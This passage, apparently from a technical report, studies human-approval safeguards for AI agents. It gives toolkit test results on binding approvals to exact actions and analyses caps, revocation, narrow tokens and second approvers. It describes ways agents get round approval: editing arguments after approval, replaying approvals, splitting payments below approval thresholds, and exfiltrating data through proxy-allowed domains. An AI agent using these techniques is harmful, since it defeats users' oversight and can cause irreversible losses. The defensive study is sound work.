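Kodathala and colleagues tested operation binding in widely used agent toolkits. They paused each agent for approval, tried to change the action before the agent resumed, and recorded what ran. The tests used a stand-in for the language model and had no human approver.

A toolkit passed if even someone who could edit the saved data could not change the action. It failed if someone could change the action through a documented feature, such as the function that resumes a paused run. Of the eight measurable cases, three passed, one passed partially and four failed.

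| Toolkit | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Passed | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Passed | It ran exactly the approved code |
| Model Context Protocol, Python toolkit | Passed | The arguments stayed on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected mismatched approvals, but someone who could edit the saved session could change the arguments |
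| LangGraph | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed |
| Agno | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed |
| Pydantic AI | Failed | It took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | Failed | A later step could change arguments that an earlier step had approved |

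Kodathala and colleagues rate the CrewAI problem as low in severity. A public report had already described the Agno problem, but they found that it persisted in a release newer than those listed as affected.

Binding alone doesn't prevent reuse. In five of the toolkits, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, an approved action such as a payment could run twice on one approval if someone restored an earlier copy of the run's state.

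These results apply to the toolkits' built-in approval features. A developer building a product with LangGraph can add the missing check. Kodathala and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

They also tested binding with scripted attacks and a simulated approver. The attacks changed an action after approval, replayed a used approval, stretched a grant to a new recipient, or redirected a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session without naming the action. None succeeded against their gateway, which stores the approved action and runs the stored copy. Binding depends less on the approver than any other approval safeguard, and toolkit developers have little reason to leave it out.

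### When an approval is a real second factor

Companies often describe an approval prompt as the agent's version of multi-factor authentication. Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval counts as a second factor only if someone who compromises the agent can't produce it and the approval is bound to the exact action that runs.

The first requirement comes from the reason for using two factors. A one-time code adds little protection to a password if the victim types both into the same fake page. Similarly, replying "yes" in the agent's chat adds little if the agent can write to that chat. The second requirement comes from European payment rules, which require a payment code to be tied to the amount and payee the customer sees. A one-time code that doesn't name the action fails this requirement even if it arrives on a separate phone.

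A session grant can pass the test if the approver signs its limits and software checks every later action against them. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, a grant applies to one tool in one session. It may allow any amount up to a maximum, or any text up to a maximum length, but it always fixes recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. An approval that covers "this tool for the session" without such limits would fail the test.

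Sending the gateway's prompts to the user's phone had no measurable benefit over showing them on a trusted display on the agent's own machine. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version offered a reusable grant and the local version didn't. The two versions also performed identically in every test on the AgentDojo benchmark.

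This result follows from the experiments' design, in which the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display. If malware could draw over the prompt or press the button, a phone would still show the true action. The phone's signature also gives other people a record they can verify. A developer may gain little from a second device if the agent runs in a well-isolated sandbox, but has more reason to use one if the agent can run programs freely on their computer.

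*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes protecting the agent's own keys in hardware too, so that an attacker can't copy them. The person would sign a limited mandate for the agent and approve individual actions from any of their devices.

### What each limit saves after a wrong yes

After the developer approves a harmful request and the software begins to carry it out, the remaining safeguards limit the harm.

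| Limit | What it can save | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | Other packages, accounts and functions | A harmful release of this package |
| Fixed destination | The secret, and data bound for other places | A harmful action at the permitted service |
| Cap on uses or spending | Everything above the cap | Everything below it |
| Revocation and rotation | Whatever the attacker hasn't done yet | Completed actions and some pending ones |
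| Second approver | The whole action, if they refuse | A request that misleads both people |

A token's permissions have to be limited at the service that accepts it, because a broker can't change what the token permits there. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing. With separate credentials, a developer who mistakenly lets the agent read from the registry hasn't also let it publish.

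Restricting each credential to a fixed destination stops a common way of stealing secrets. When Kenney and colleagues gave the sandbox access to a GitHub credential and called OpenAI's service instead, the call failed because the broker attached no credential. But the agent can still misuse a permitted destination. Anthropic warns that an agent behind a proxy can send data to any domain the proxy allows. A site where anyone can create an account is therefore a poor choice for the proxy's allowlist, because an attacker could receive the data through their own account.

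Caps work best when harm adds up. If a grant allows n payments of at most a each, and at most B in total, the attacker can take no more than

min(n × a, B).

If a user mistakenly approves ten payments of up to $50 each, a total cap of $200 limits the possible loss to $200 instead of $500. The cap has to cover everything the agent does. Kodathala and colleagues had a scripted agent split $500 into ten payments, each small enough to need no approval. The attack always succeeded without a combined limit and never with one. By default, their gateway requires a new approval once the agent has taken five actions other than reads, or spent $200, within ten minutes, and existing grants don't satisfy that requirement.

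Counting uses correctly is hard. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of permission to buy one item. If two agents both check the limit before either has bought anything, both may go ahead, so the software must check and reserve the remaining quantity in one indivisible step. Retries can also exceed the limit, because the shop may already have completed a purchase that timed out, and a second attempt could buy another item.

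Revocation cuts off a grant or a token early. In the earlier formula, an attacker who takes control at time t_c can use the secret at most v(T − t_c) times before the grant ends at T. If revocation takes effect at t_r, the limit becomes

N ≤ v(min(T, t_r) − t_c).

In the earlier example of an eight-hour session, the attacker had time for 420 uploads at one a minute. If the developer notices 20 minutes after the attacker takes control, and revocation takes another five minutes to reach the registry, the attacker has time for 25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from noticing quickly, so a notification after each upload may help more than a faster way to revoke.

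According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), checking the registry for revocation before accepting a token adds a network step, and therefore a delay, to each transaction. A service that skips the check may accept a token the developer has already revoked. Short expiry times reduce this risk because the token soon stops working anyway.

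If the agent never held the token, the developer can cancel the agent's grant at the broker and keep the token. If the token may have leaked, the developer needs to rotate it, which means replacing it and having the registry reject the old one. Yu and colleagues note that re-encrypting a stored secret isn't enough, because anyone who already has a copy of the secret can still use it.

A second approver is the only limit in the table that can stop the first harmful use after the developer has said yes. Suppose each of two people wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 1%. But if both believe the same urgent message, the second might accept 60% of the requests the first wrongly accepted, and 6% would get through. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments described so far tested a second human approver. The arithmetic suggests choosing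 someone who hasn't seen the message and can check the release independently. A colleague who assumes the first person has checked it adds much less protection.

A model could also be the second approver. It wouldn't get tired, but it may rely on the same misleading context as the person. According to Kodathala and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't count a model's advice as approval when a human's is required.

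### Combining the limits with a session grant

A session grant lets the agent act without asking until the session ends. Narrow tokens, fixed destinations and caps limit how much it can do in that time. They don't remove the main drawback of session-scoped consent, but they reduce what an attacker gains by compromising the agent after approval.

In the release example, the developer could use two tokens. The first would let the agent download private dependencies and upload to a test registry. A session grant suits this token because the agent uses it often and mistakes are usually repairable. The second would let the agent publish only this package to the public registry. A broker would hold this token, send it only to that registry, and require consent for each use, tied to the exact file being uploaded. The consent prompt would also go to a second maintainer.

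The developer would answer a prompt only when a version is ready to publish. By then the final file exists, so somebody can compare it with the source code. An attacker who compromised the agent during the session could waste time and disrupt the test registry, but would still need the developer's approval for the public release.

If the developer prefers a session grant for publishing too, a cap of one or two uploads is worth adding. It stops the attacker from publishing another altered release after the developer has withdrawn the first, though it doesn't prevent the first. The broker should keep the count, and the cap has to survive a restart of the agent, because otherwise a compromised agent could reset the count. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permission that the service consumes in the same indivisible step as the action, to close any gap between the service's check and the upload.

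### Harm that stays done

Some harm is permanent as soon as the agent acts. If the agent emails customer records to an attacker, revoking its access prevents another email but doesn't bring the records back. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking the agent's credential also doesn't cancel requests already on their way to a service. After a timeout, the developer may not know whether the service completed those requests, so they have to ask the service before deciding what to repair.

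Publishing a package is partly reversible. The developer can withdraw the release, but people who have installed it still have the altered code, and the attacker still has any secrets the code stole from their machines. A bank may be able to recover some payments.

A broker can also release lasting access through the result it returns. Yu and colleagues keep the stored secret out of that result but note that a service's response may contain sensitive data or further authority. For example, if the developer approves a call that creates an access token, the response may deliver that token to the agent. The token would outlast the grant, like other access that an agent sets up during a session. Designers should treat creating a credential as a separate operation with its own prompt, and have the broker store the new credential instead of passing it on.

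After the developer cuts off access to a database, copies of data that the agent read legitimately may remain in its memory, logs and files, and the agent can still send them to any destination it can reach. For records that must never leak, it is safest to give the session a token that can't read them.
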